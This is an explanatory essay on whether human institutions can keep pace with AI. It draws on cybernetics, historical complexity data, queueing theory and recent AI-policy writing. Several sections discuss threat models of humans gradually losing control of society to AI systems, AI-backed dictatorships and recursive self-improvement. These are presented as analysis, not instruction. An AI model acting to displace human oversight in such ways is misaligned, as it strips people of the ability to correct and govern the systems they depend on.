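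People don't always find such arrangements. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many societies shrank because they never developed institutions to control a larger area or failed to adjust to new conditions. Some went through several cycles of expansion and collapse, in which people may have tried new rules and built on earlier attempts until something worked. The adaptive view therefore allows for some polities to fail, but it requires people to find solutions often enough, and keep enough of them, that the next attempt starts further ahead.

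### How many responses a society needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), worked out how varied a controller's responses must be. His principle of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances it must cancel require. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the principle as an inequality, which can be written in terms of entropy, or average uncertainty:

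H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K

Here D stands for the disturbances, R for the controller's responses, E for the outcomes and K for the uncertainty that passive buffers remove. The entropy H of *n* equally likely possibilities is log₂ *n* bits. For example, six well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle six bits of uncertainty.

Suppose a town faces 64 equally likely kinds of emergency and has eight possible responses but no buffers, so two different emergencies that get the same response end differently. Any one outcome, such as "everyone is safe", can then follow from at most eight emergencies, one for each response. The 64 emergencies must therefore lead to at least eight outcomes, however the town chooses its responses. The same limit can be calculated in bits. The emergencies carry 6 bits of uncertainty and the responses at most 3, so at least 3 bits remain in the outcomes, which requires at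 least eight of them. To make every emergency end in safety, the town would need 64 responses.

Buffers reduce this number without anyone having to identify the emergency. A full granary helps in much the same way after a drought, a flood or a plague of locusts. If the town's reserves removed 2 bits, its eight responses could bring the outcomes down to two kinds. Reserves and specialised knowledge can partly replace each other, so a society that has spent its reserves on administration, as Tainter thinks Rome did, needs more knowledge to be equally safe.

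A society can do much worse than the minimum the law sets. A town with 64 responses still fails if nobody can tell which emergency has begun. Predictable outcomes can also be bad. Conant and Ashby's possible tests of regulation include whether outcomes have low entropy and whether they fall within a set of goals. A government that reliably produced famine would pass the first test and fail the second. New parts of a society don't always add responses, either. If five offices must all approve an evacuation, the town has more roles and links but can do fewer things in time.

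### The limits of hierarchy

Responses also have to be large enough. A thousand households with a bucket each have plenty of variety, but they can't hold back a river. Yaneer Bar-Yam's NECSI article on rising complexity accounts for size with a "complexity profile", which counts how many independent behaviours of a system are visible at a given scale or larger. Scale here means roughly how many parts act together. The table applies the profile to three hypothetical ways of organising 1,000 people.

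| Organisation | Behaviours at scale 1 and above | At scale 40 and above | At scale 500 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd in which everyone acts alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| An army that marches as one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One project of 500 people, ten teams of 40, and 100 people working alone | 111 | 11 | 1 |

The mixed society can build a dam and still do 110 other things. It has less small-scale variety than the crowd because people who work together can't also act independently. Bar-Yam notes that this trade-off holds only while material and energy stay fixed. Population growth and fossil fuels let industrial societies become more complex at every scale at once, which fits Tainter's view of how much they depend on energy.

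Large groups have often coordinated through hierarchies. In an idealised hierarchy, two workers who affect each other can coordinate only through a manager they share. The largest parts of the organisation must therefore coordinate through the person at the top, so their joint behaviour can't be more complex than one person can handle. Bar-Yam concludes that a hierarchy increases the scale of an individual's behaviour but not its complexity. Ancient armies worked within this limit because thousands of soldiers did much the same thing. As tasks became more varied, organisations gave each manager fewer subordinates and added layers of management to filter information on its way up. These changes help until the collective task is too complex for any one person.

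A network avoids this limit because its members coordinate directly. Bar-Yam's example is the food supply of a large city, where thousands of restaurants and shops with different needs get their deliveries without anyone directing the whole system. A central planner would have to simplify the problem first, and Bar-Yam points out that communist countries offered only a few products in a few shops. He doubted that a computer program could do the job, partly because getting the data in and out would be difficult. His doubt matters to anyone who hopes AI will increase management capacity, the amount of information, decisions and disputes that an institution can handle properly in a given time.

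Bar-Yam's account supports the adaptive view because it describes people changing how they coordinate when the old way stops working. But on this account, an institution that relies on its hierarchy will also reach a limit that a better leader can't remove, and the networks that replace the hierarchy can pass on failures as well as help. Bar-Yam also says that being able to respond does not guarantee survival, and that individuals can't fully understand a civilisation more complex than they are.

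His limit is hard to test, because he accepts that real hierarchies contain lateral links. Large ministries and companies have remained common since he wrote in 2002, but he could attribute their success to links missing from their official charts.

### What the Seshat data show

Historical data offer a partial check on these ideas. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used the Seshat databank to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over about 10,000 years. They recorded which polity held each region at every century mark, from the start of farming to just before industrialisation. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

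Turchin and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of measurements along which the cases differ most. A single combination, or component, captured 77.2 per cent of the variation, although they had expected to need two, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else. If the nine characteristics had been unrelated, each component would have captured only about 11 per cent. Some overlap is unsurprising because three of the nine measure size, but writing, money and government rose with the others.

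Turchin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern held across the world. They set aside all the societies in one region, estimated the relationships between characteristics from the rest, and used those relationships to predict each characteristic of the societies they had set aside. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.62 over all regions, with 0.91 for North America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had only eight polities to predict.

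In most regions complexity rose over time, often in sudden jumps after long periods with little change. Declines were frequent and sometimes dramatic, but societies did not always lose everything they had built. Italy had writing, texts and coins before Rome's great expansion, and kept them after Rome fell. Turchin and colleagues suggest that such remnants may help a polity return to its former size, and call the overall pattern ratchet-like. This is the best historical evidence for complexity as a stock of solutions, because some of the solutions outlasted the state that used them.

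Shin, Price and colleagues (*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found more structure in it. They describe the 414 cases as data points from 285 polities, so some polities appear more than once. They also point out that one component can capture most of the variation and still hide how societies develop. For example, points along a sine wave lie close to a straight line if the wave is long and flat enough, but the line doesn't show their rise and fall.

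Shin and colleagues found the wave in the second component, which captures only 6 per cent of the variation. This component contrasts size with the ability to process information, mainly through writing, texts and money. The least complex societies mostly grew in size until they reached what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, where information processing began to improve faster than size. Beyond a later Information Threshold, size again grew faster. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC. The Kansai region of Japan crossed the second between AD 400 and 500, and by 600 it had a national treasury, a script and fiscal policies based on Chinese models, and a formal law code. Its dominant clan also expanded its territory between 400 and 600.

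Shin and colleagues infer that poor information processing can hold back a polity's growth until better records and exchange allow it to continue. If so, societies overcame a shortage of management capacity by becoming more complex in these particular ways. Shin and colleagues also found no small society with sophisticated information processing, which suggests that growth created the need for it.

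The Inca of Cuzco were the only society in the American sample to pass the Information Threshold, yet they scored very low on the second component. Either an empire could grow large without much information processing, or the measures undervalue the *quipu*, the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. Shin and colleagues emphasise that their thresholds are porous. The American sample also leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs.

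They also raise the possibility that some polities collapsed because their size outgrew their ability to process information. If so, more complexity might have either saved or destroyed them, depending on the kind. Seshat is still too small to test this idea.

In another reanalysis, *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) grouped 271 past societies from a revised version of the databank and found two broad types containing five smaller clusters. Shin and colleagues had also found two clusters, but concluded that they were probably an artefact of how complex societies already were when their records in Seshat begin. The field has little independent evidence to settle such disputes. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the quantitative study of history, covers sixteen works on the evolution of social complexity. Eight are quantitative, and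 six of those use Seshat.

### Causes of complexity, and whether it makes people safer

Even if complexity increased in roughly this way, the correlations do not show why. Larger harvests could have fed larger populations, which then needed officials, or officials could have organised the irrigation that produced the larger harvests. *Evolving the Anthropocene* lists productivity, population, complexity and energy use among the things that rise together, and leaves open which came first.

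Turchin and his colleagues later compared possible causes directly, using more than a hundred variables on 373 societies, according to Complexity Science Hub's *The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution*. The best explanation combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Competition between groups favoured societies that were larger, stored more information and could mobilise more people. The data offered little support for many influential theories.

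This result only partly supports the adaptive view. A society that can feed and organise a large army has solved the problem of defence. But if complex societies spread mainly because they could defeat or absorb their neighbours, their spread doesn't show that they protected people better from famine, disease or the failure of their own institutions.

The Seshat index doesn't measure safety either. Turchin and colleagues state that more complex societies are not necessarily better, and a collapse may not show up in their charts. If a large neighbour immediately takes over a fallen polity's territory, the region's score may hardly change, even though the people there have lived through the end of their state.

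Deaths from natural disasters measure protection more directly, though only for recent decades. Reported deaths from weather, climate and water disasters fell from more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, according to the World Meteorological Organization's 2021 atlas. The world's population nearly doubled in between, so the risk per person fell by more than three-quarters. The organisation attributes much of this decline to early warning and disaster management. Both are products of complexity, since even a cyclone warning needs satellites, forecasters, broadcasters and people who know where the shelters are. More than 90% of the deaths from 1970 to 2019 occurred in developing countries.

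A few enormous disasters dominate the early figures. The cyclone of 1970 in what is now Bangladesh killed about 300,000 people, so the decline looks smaller if the comparison starts in a quieter decade. Governments often fail to record deaths from heat, and the atlas leaves out earthquakes, epidemics and wars. The effects of growing complexity are also hard to separate from those of growing wealth, such as sturdier houses and better roads. The figures are good evidence that modern societies cope better with familiar storms, floods and droughts, but weak evidence about a shock much larger than any since 1970, because a society that copes with smaller shocks may still fail under a larger one.

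### Decaying parts in a growing whole

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks that human society improves over time, but he doubts that its individual institutions do. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he contrasts systems that rot with systems that improve. Organisms age and die, while the biosphere accumulates innovations. Firms grow more slowly as they age, while industries with many diverse firms keep innovating. Empires rise and fall, but he says in *Rot*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, that human society as a whole has grown larger and more sophisticated.

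Hanson, who spent nine years as a software engineer, thinks people understand rot best in software. A stored program doesn't wear out, but it becomes harder to change usefully. Programmers start with parts they can change separately. Each new demand then requires matching changes in several parts, and from then on programmers have to change those parts together. They can tidy up the structure, but this works less well each time, and eventually they throw the program away and start again. Code for matrix operations is an exception that can keep working for decades, because mathematicians don't change the definitions.

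In a competitive system, rot in one unit does limited harm because better units replace it. Where competition is weak, a decayed institution can carry on unnoticed. Hanson's example is armies, which often fight badly when war starts after a long peace. He therefore worries about global governance. Governments already follow similar policies on pandemics, finance, nuclear power and aviation, and a policy-maker who departs far from the consensus takes a risk. If a single system governed the whole world and rotted, no outside rival could replace it. A world government that saw the danger might even forbid change.

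Hanson presents this as a question to investigate, and his examples vary in strength. Research he cites found that a firm's death rate does not seem to depend on its age, so slower growth in an old firm is not a sign that it will soon fail. His general idea does fit Turchin's later findings. If competition between societies drove much of the growth in complexity, a world without competition would lose that pressure to improve. But many of the improvements came through conquest, and growth of the whole does little to help people in the part that fails.

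Competition doesn't always preserve variety either. Callard told Hanson that fierce competition for places and publication in philosophy had made applicants and papers more alike. Shin and colleagues found that polities also became more alike after passing the Information Threshold, and suggest tougher competition as a plausible cause. If all the competitors end up with the same institutions, the same shock can defeat them all, so having many competitors protects the whole much less than Hanson's argument assumes.

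Defenders of the adaptive view have a better answer than competition alone. A reader who replied to Hanson's essay argued that systems survive when their parts can act independently, share solutions and take over from parts that fail. Centralised systems fail, the reader argued, when they control their parts so tightly that the parts can only fail together. A world body could deal with planet-wide threats and leave almost everything else to smaller units. Countries could then share warnings of an epidemic while running different hospitals, growing different crops and trying different rules. Hanson himself asks whether it would be enough to keep global systems simple and modular.

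Such a world would be highly complex but could keep failures small. It would also fit Bar-Yam's account, since no central leader would have to understand everything. The reader added that the ideal balance between central rules and local freedom is unknowable. People would have to find it by trial and error, which is safe only if the other units can still help when one makes a mistake.

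## The case that AI breaks the historical pattern

Trial and error takes time and requires someone to notice the errors. People who think AI breaks the historical pattern doubt that institutions will have enough time, or enough people in a position to notice errors. Their case, which can be called the outpacing argument, has four premises.

1. Past societies adapted over decades or longer, and people did the adapting.
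2. AI raises the rate at which new products, disputes, threats and rules arrive.
3. Management capacity does not rise as fast.
4. Some of the resulting errors cannot be undone.

If all four are true, institutions will fall behind, and their long record of coping is weak evidence that they will catch up in time to prevent permanent harm.

The argument changes a great deal if any premise is false. If institutions have often adapted within months, as governments do in wartime, then fast change has precedents and AI is less of a break with the past, though it could still overload a particular court or ministry. If AI brings institutions little extra work, perhaps because firms adopt it slowly, it won't outpace them. If management capacity keeps up, the extra work gets done and the hopeful reading of history still holds. And if people can reverse every error, falling behind means some bad years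 followed by recovery, as it did in the early industrial cities.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of society's capacity to control them. They point out that a widening gap may be harmless if the safeguards still have an adequate margin, while a constant gap may already be unsafe. The outpacing argument therefore needs both a difference in growth rates and a reason to think that the margin is small or will soon run out.

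### Why a long record of coping gives little warning

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how an institution can use up its margin with few outward signs. Imagine a court that can decide 100 cases a month. Cases arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and the court hears them one at a time. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from filing to decision, in months, is

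time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Filings a month | Average time per case | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 months (about 14 hours) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 months (3 days) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 months | 999 |

Cases wait even when the court has time to spare overall, because filings come in bunches and idle time can't be saved for busy weeks. When filings rise from 50 to 90 a month, the average case takes about two and a half days longer. A further rise to 99 adds 27 days. At 100 or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit. With 110 filings a month, the court would have about 1,200 undecided cases after ten years, a full year's work.

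Now suppose the court starts with 50 filings a month, and filings grow by 30 per cent a year while capacity grows by 5 per cent. After two years and nine months, the formula still gives an average of less than three days per case. Six months later, filings exceed capacity. Actual delays would rise even later than the formula predicts, because it describes a long-run average and a court near its limit takes years to build up its full delay. A historian who looked only at delays would have concluded, almost until filings exceeded capacity, that this court handled growth well.

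Real courts can keep their backlogs from growing endlessly by appointing judges, encouraging settlements or simplifying procedure, and long delays also discourage people from filing. But management capacity includes only what an institution can handle properly. A court that keeps its backlog steady by giving each case less attention or discouraging people from filing is still overloaded, and the result is careless decisions and unheard disputes.

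The queue also explains how further growth of a familiar kind can break a historical pattern. An increase from 50 filings to 90 keeps the court within its limit, but a smaller increase from 90 to 110 takes it past that limit. We can't use the model to determine where any real institution's limit lies, or how close AI will bring the institution to it.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this would demand of institutions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20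 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, but people can't think, talk or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a small real example, they cite the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

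Their forecast depends on a difference in growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The computation used in notable training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to roughly a third each year.

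Such growth could take institutions by surprise because, as with the court, the early figures give little idea of what is coming. Suppose AI now does 1 per cent as much research as humans, and its contribution grows tenfold a year while the human contribution grows by 4 per cent. Total research effort would rise by about 13 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and more than 400 per cent in the third.

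Existing measurements are narrower and track how long a task AI can complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a system completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of about four months for the length of cyber tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. In May 2026 METR warned, in *Task-Completion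 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Laws take much longer than four months to write. If a bill takes two years to draft and pass, and the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, then by the time the bill becomes law, AI systems can complete tasks 64 times as long as when drafting began. Legislators can't solve this simply by starting sooner, because they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

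But AI's ability to complete longer programming tasks does not automatically mean more work for courts and regulators. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture, and they think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments take time. Slow institutions can also hold change back, since a drug can't be sold until a regulator approves it, and a slow regulator therefore delays the drug rather than falling behind it. The argument from speed is strongest where nobody needs permission, as with most software, or where delay lets a rival get ahead, as in an arms race.

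AI could also speed up institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that advice from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might help significantly. But they expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit how fast people can make good decisions. Some problems will arrive before such advice is available and trustworthy. Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, may be possible only before then, because whoever comes out ahead will have less reason to sign.

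### When complexity becomes cheap

AI could give institutions more to do even without new inventions, because it makes rules, contracts and software cheaper to produce. The blogger Vivek Haldar, in *The Complexity Ratchet*, compares this to the arrival of the spreadsheet. He argues that spreadsheets made complicated financial arrangements so easy to create that firms needed more accountants to keep up with them, although people had feared that spreadsheets would wipe out accountancy. He also doubts that the United States Congress would have bills thousands of pages long without word processors. Haldar offers no data, and his guess that the number of accountants grew ten- or a hundredfold is hard to take literally.

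The mechanism can work with much smaller numbers. Suppose a lawyer spends 10 hours drafting a contract and the other side spends 4 hours checking it. AI then cuts the drafting to 1 hour, and companies start writing four contracts where they used to write one, because they now want written terms for deals they once settled with a handshake. Drafting the four contracts takes 4 hours and checking them takes 16, so the total rises from 14 hours to 20 even though each contract takes a tenth as long to draft. The people who check contracts now do four times as much work, and a court may later have to interpret any of the four.

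The person who adds a protective clause benefits from it, but other people have to read it, so writers have little reason to limit how many they add. There is some evidence that AI shifts work toward reading. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), cites research that found generative AI can lower productivity, partly because people move from producing work to evaluating what the AI has produced.

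Easier drafting and programming can also help firms get around rules. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that when regulators sort AI systems into risk categories, developers split up or relabel their systems to avoid the stricter categories. Regulators may then add categories to stop this, which creates more rules to follow and more boundaries to dispute. Paz presents this as a general tendency of complex systems and doesn't measure how often it happens.

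One reply is that AI can read contracts as well as write them. If it also made checking ten times faster, the four contracts would take four hours to draft and 1.6 to check, a total of 5.6 hours compared with the original 14. Haldar raises this possibility himself, citing farming, which became so much more productive that the world now needs far fewer farmers. He leans towards accountants as the better comparison, because people can eat only so much but financial structures have no natural limit to their complexity, though he admits that nobody knows yet.

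Making checking easier removes the overload only if the effort per check falls faster than the volume grows. Someone must also decide the disputes that remain and answer for the decisions. A court could hand those decisions to AI too, which might clear its backlog, but it would give up the human involvement that, according to the next argument, keeps institutions answerable to people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

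*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their societies without AI suddenly seizing power. It gives two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions have also depended on people to function. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century.

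This dependence has limited how badly institutions can treat people. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with humans, who can refuse orders. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't, and states will face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they rely less on taxing them.

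Law could change in the same way. Officials might use AI to draft, interpret and apply legislation, until citizens could not understand their own obligations without AI. Politicians would still vote on bills, but they would increasingly ask AI systems what to pass and even what the existing law was. People might be richer than they are now but have less and less say in how society developed. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet their basic needs.

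Hartzog and Silbey focus on how institutions correct themselves. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a whole field, such as medicine or law, rather than a single organisation, such as a hospital or court. One of their examples is the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to defeat polio. After the vaccine succeeded, the charity turned to preventing birth defects and infant deaths. They argue that this kind of adaptation needs people who know the work and can debate its purpose.

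Hartzog and Silbey think AI weakens this ability in several ways. People who hand tasks to AI lose skills and stop passing them on. Automated decisions hide the rules and remove the moments when someone might have objected. People who deal mainly with AI also have fewer of the relationships that make honest disagreement possible. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that proved to be a false alarm. They doubt an AI system in his place would have had any impetus to defy the rules.

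One paper concludes that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that the paper seems to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. His argument is in an abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in 2026, quotes Perlman's example of people who can't get a lawyer, for whom flawed help from AI may replace no help at all. Horwitz adds that people were already losing respect for institutions and their rules before AI arrived, and he likens AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already on fire.

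Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but says its criticism applies to current approaches to AI, not every possible approach. Together with Perlman's objection, this makes "death sentence" hard to defend. A narrower claim still holds, because an institution can become harder to correct even as its service improves. For example, a benefits office might use AI to decide claims faster and with fewer mistakes. If economic change later made one of its rules unfair, the office might have nobody left who had dealt with enough claimants to notice. Horwitz thinks Hartzog and Silbey's paper is valuable mainly for its attention to these internal roles and relationships, and not only to what institutions produce.

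Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would find it hard to vote to stop their influence from shrinking, even if they saw it happening, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Remedies can also create the same problem in another area. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

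Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil states. It has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state has a rich source of income besides its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials. Every state so far has needed people in at least some of these roles, so history offers no direct test of their claim. Their prediction also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, for example by causing unrest or reducing the consumer spending that helps to pay for AI.

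### Errors that cannot be undone

An institution that falls behind can catch up later, unless something irreversible happens first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an AI-driven burst of technological progress to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction and about who controls superintelligent AI. A dictator with AI police and soldiers, for instance, would have less to fear from the mutinies and uprisings that have ended other dictatorships.

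Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to show that the damage would be permanent. People who delegate decisions to AI have not lost control for good if they keep the right to take those decisions back, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Even a worldwide disaster may leave survivors who can rebuild, since people live in many places and circumstances.

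People who fear permanent errors can answer that a society may lose the ability to reverse a mistake while everything seems to be going well. Suppose a ministry replaced its caseworkers with AI ten years ago. The minister still has the legal power to switch the system off, but the caseworkers have retired and nobody has trained successors. Returning the decisions to humans would take years, during which people would still need their pensions and permits. Keeping a reserve of trained caseworkers would prevent this, but like other spare capacity, it would be an early target for budget cuts.

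## The case that institutions will adapt to AI, partly by using it

Even when an AI system can do caseworkers' jobs, a ministry can't replace them until it has bought a product, connected it to old records, rewritten its procedures and decided who answers for mistakes. People who expect institutions to absorb AI think such steps will spread the change over decades, leaving time to notice and correct errors. Some add that existing law already covers most of what AI can do wrong. Others add that AI will do much of the extra work it creates, although slow adoption is a problem for this claim.

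### Change at the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools under human control. They separate four things that people often lump together as progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product or application. Adoption is the decision to use that product, and diffusion is the wider social process that spreads its use. In a legal example from a review in Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion.

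Most of AI's benefits and harms come from people using it, so a sudden jump in its abilities need not cause a sudden jump in its effects. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up clearly in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

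Progress is also slower where errors can cause harm. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only hours because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but they took more than two decades because developers could not safely put half-trained cars on every road. On this view, the doubling times that METR reports describe invention, whereas courts and ministries mostly have to deal with diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use.

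Evidence on how fast people are adopting AI is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But use rose sharply when GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. A supplier can evidently remove some barriers quickly, though switching people to a better model is far easier than reorganising a benefits office.

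AI might also do some of the reorganising, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent might learn a firm's procedures and connect itself to the firm's records. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, that privacy rules restrict what it can share, and that experiments on people are slow for good reasons. These limits lie outside the AI, so a better model does not remove them. This argument is convincing for medicine and driving, but less so for office work that a firm can easily undo.

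In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted they had been wrong to blame cognitive bias for the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast. New capabilities now reach users at once, whereas high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to automate AI research, known as recursive self-improvement, but that researchers were nowhere close to this.

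In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will regularly test for recursive self-improvement. In its first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But the original essay held that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, whereas the new one calls for "dramatic institutional change" and treats bottlenecks such as slow clinical trials as things to reform. Their claim is now less reassuring, because it depends on people improving institutions as well as on institutions being slow.

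### Resilience and the adaptation cycle

Slow adoption does not protect against people who want to do harm. A criminal can use a new hacking tool the day it appears, while a hospital may need a year to approve a defence against it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees with them about jobs but thinks the risks are abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from releasing some systems.

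Kapoor and Narayanan prefer investing in resilience to restricting access to the best models. They estimate that restrictions gain a few months at most, since models that anyone can download soon catch up. Restrictions also rely on a single barrier, which could fail after one breakthrough that made training cheaper. Resilience spreads protection across several defences. For example, screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

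Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to expose its flaws, have for years found weaknesses on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, yet they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Even so, 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the early days of the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They also concede that resilience needs a government that can pass laws, fund defences and coordinate agencies, and that the American federal government is not known for doing this well.

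*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people spot a harm, choose a response and put it into practice. A response can avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, some fraudsters use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives. Prosecuting the sellers of voice-cloning kits would help to avoid the fraud. A bank could defend its customers by delaying unusual transfers for a day, and victims could be given refunds as a remedy. It often makes sense to use all three responses, because each addresses some of the harm that the others miss.

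Bernardi and colleagues give falling pedestrian deaths in Britain as an example of a society adapting in this way, and stress that such adaptation usually takes planning. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists many of the measures that made cars safer, including speed limits, drink-driving campaigns, seat belts and airbags. But it dates the peak of complaints about car safety to 1965, when cars had been common in America for about forty years. This kind of adaptation, like airline safety, depends on frequent, small failures, so it is a poor guide to a harm that might happen only once.

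### Old rules for new machines

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts develop much of the law by deciding individual disputes, and each decision guides later ones. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general principles developed this way can govern AI as they governed earlier technologies, and that legislatures should change the law rarely, modestly and in general terms.

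Defamation, one of the areas Dickinson discusses, shows how this could work. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells a customer that a plumber was convicted of fraud, the customer cancels a job, and the plumber sues the developer. Under the old law, the case broadly depends on whether the statement was false, reached someone else and did harm, and whether the defendant was at fault. Only fault is difficult, because nobody at the company wrote the statement. The judge decides that fault depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer had tested for such errors and had no warning of this one, so the plumber loses.

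A second plumber reports a similar falsehood, and she wins her case because the developer left it uncorrected for six months. In a third case, a newspaper prints a chatbot's accusation without checking it, and the court treats the paper like any other that repeats a false rumour. Developers have learned that they need a working complaints procedure, and editors have learned that they can't blame the chatbot. No legislature has had to define a chatbot or predict what the next one will do.

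Dickinson thinks legislatures make worse guesses than courts because legislatures have to write rules before anyone knows how a technology will develop, and large companies help shape those rules. He cites a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Detailed regulations also take agencies a long time to amend, so rules for a particular technology can remain after it has changed.

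But case law develops only after somebody has been hurt, has found out who did it and can afford to sue. If the first plumber never learns why customers have stopped calling, no court will rule on what happened to him. Even when people do sue, general principles can take a long time to spread. In 1852 New York's highest court held a medicine dealer liable to a woman who had taken his mislabelled poison, although she had not bought it from him. It was 1916 before the same court, in a case about a car with a defective wheel, extended that duty to makers of any product that would be dangerous if carelessly made.

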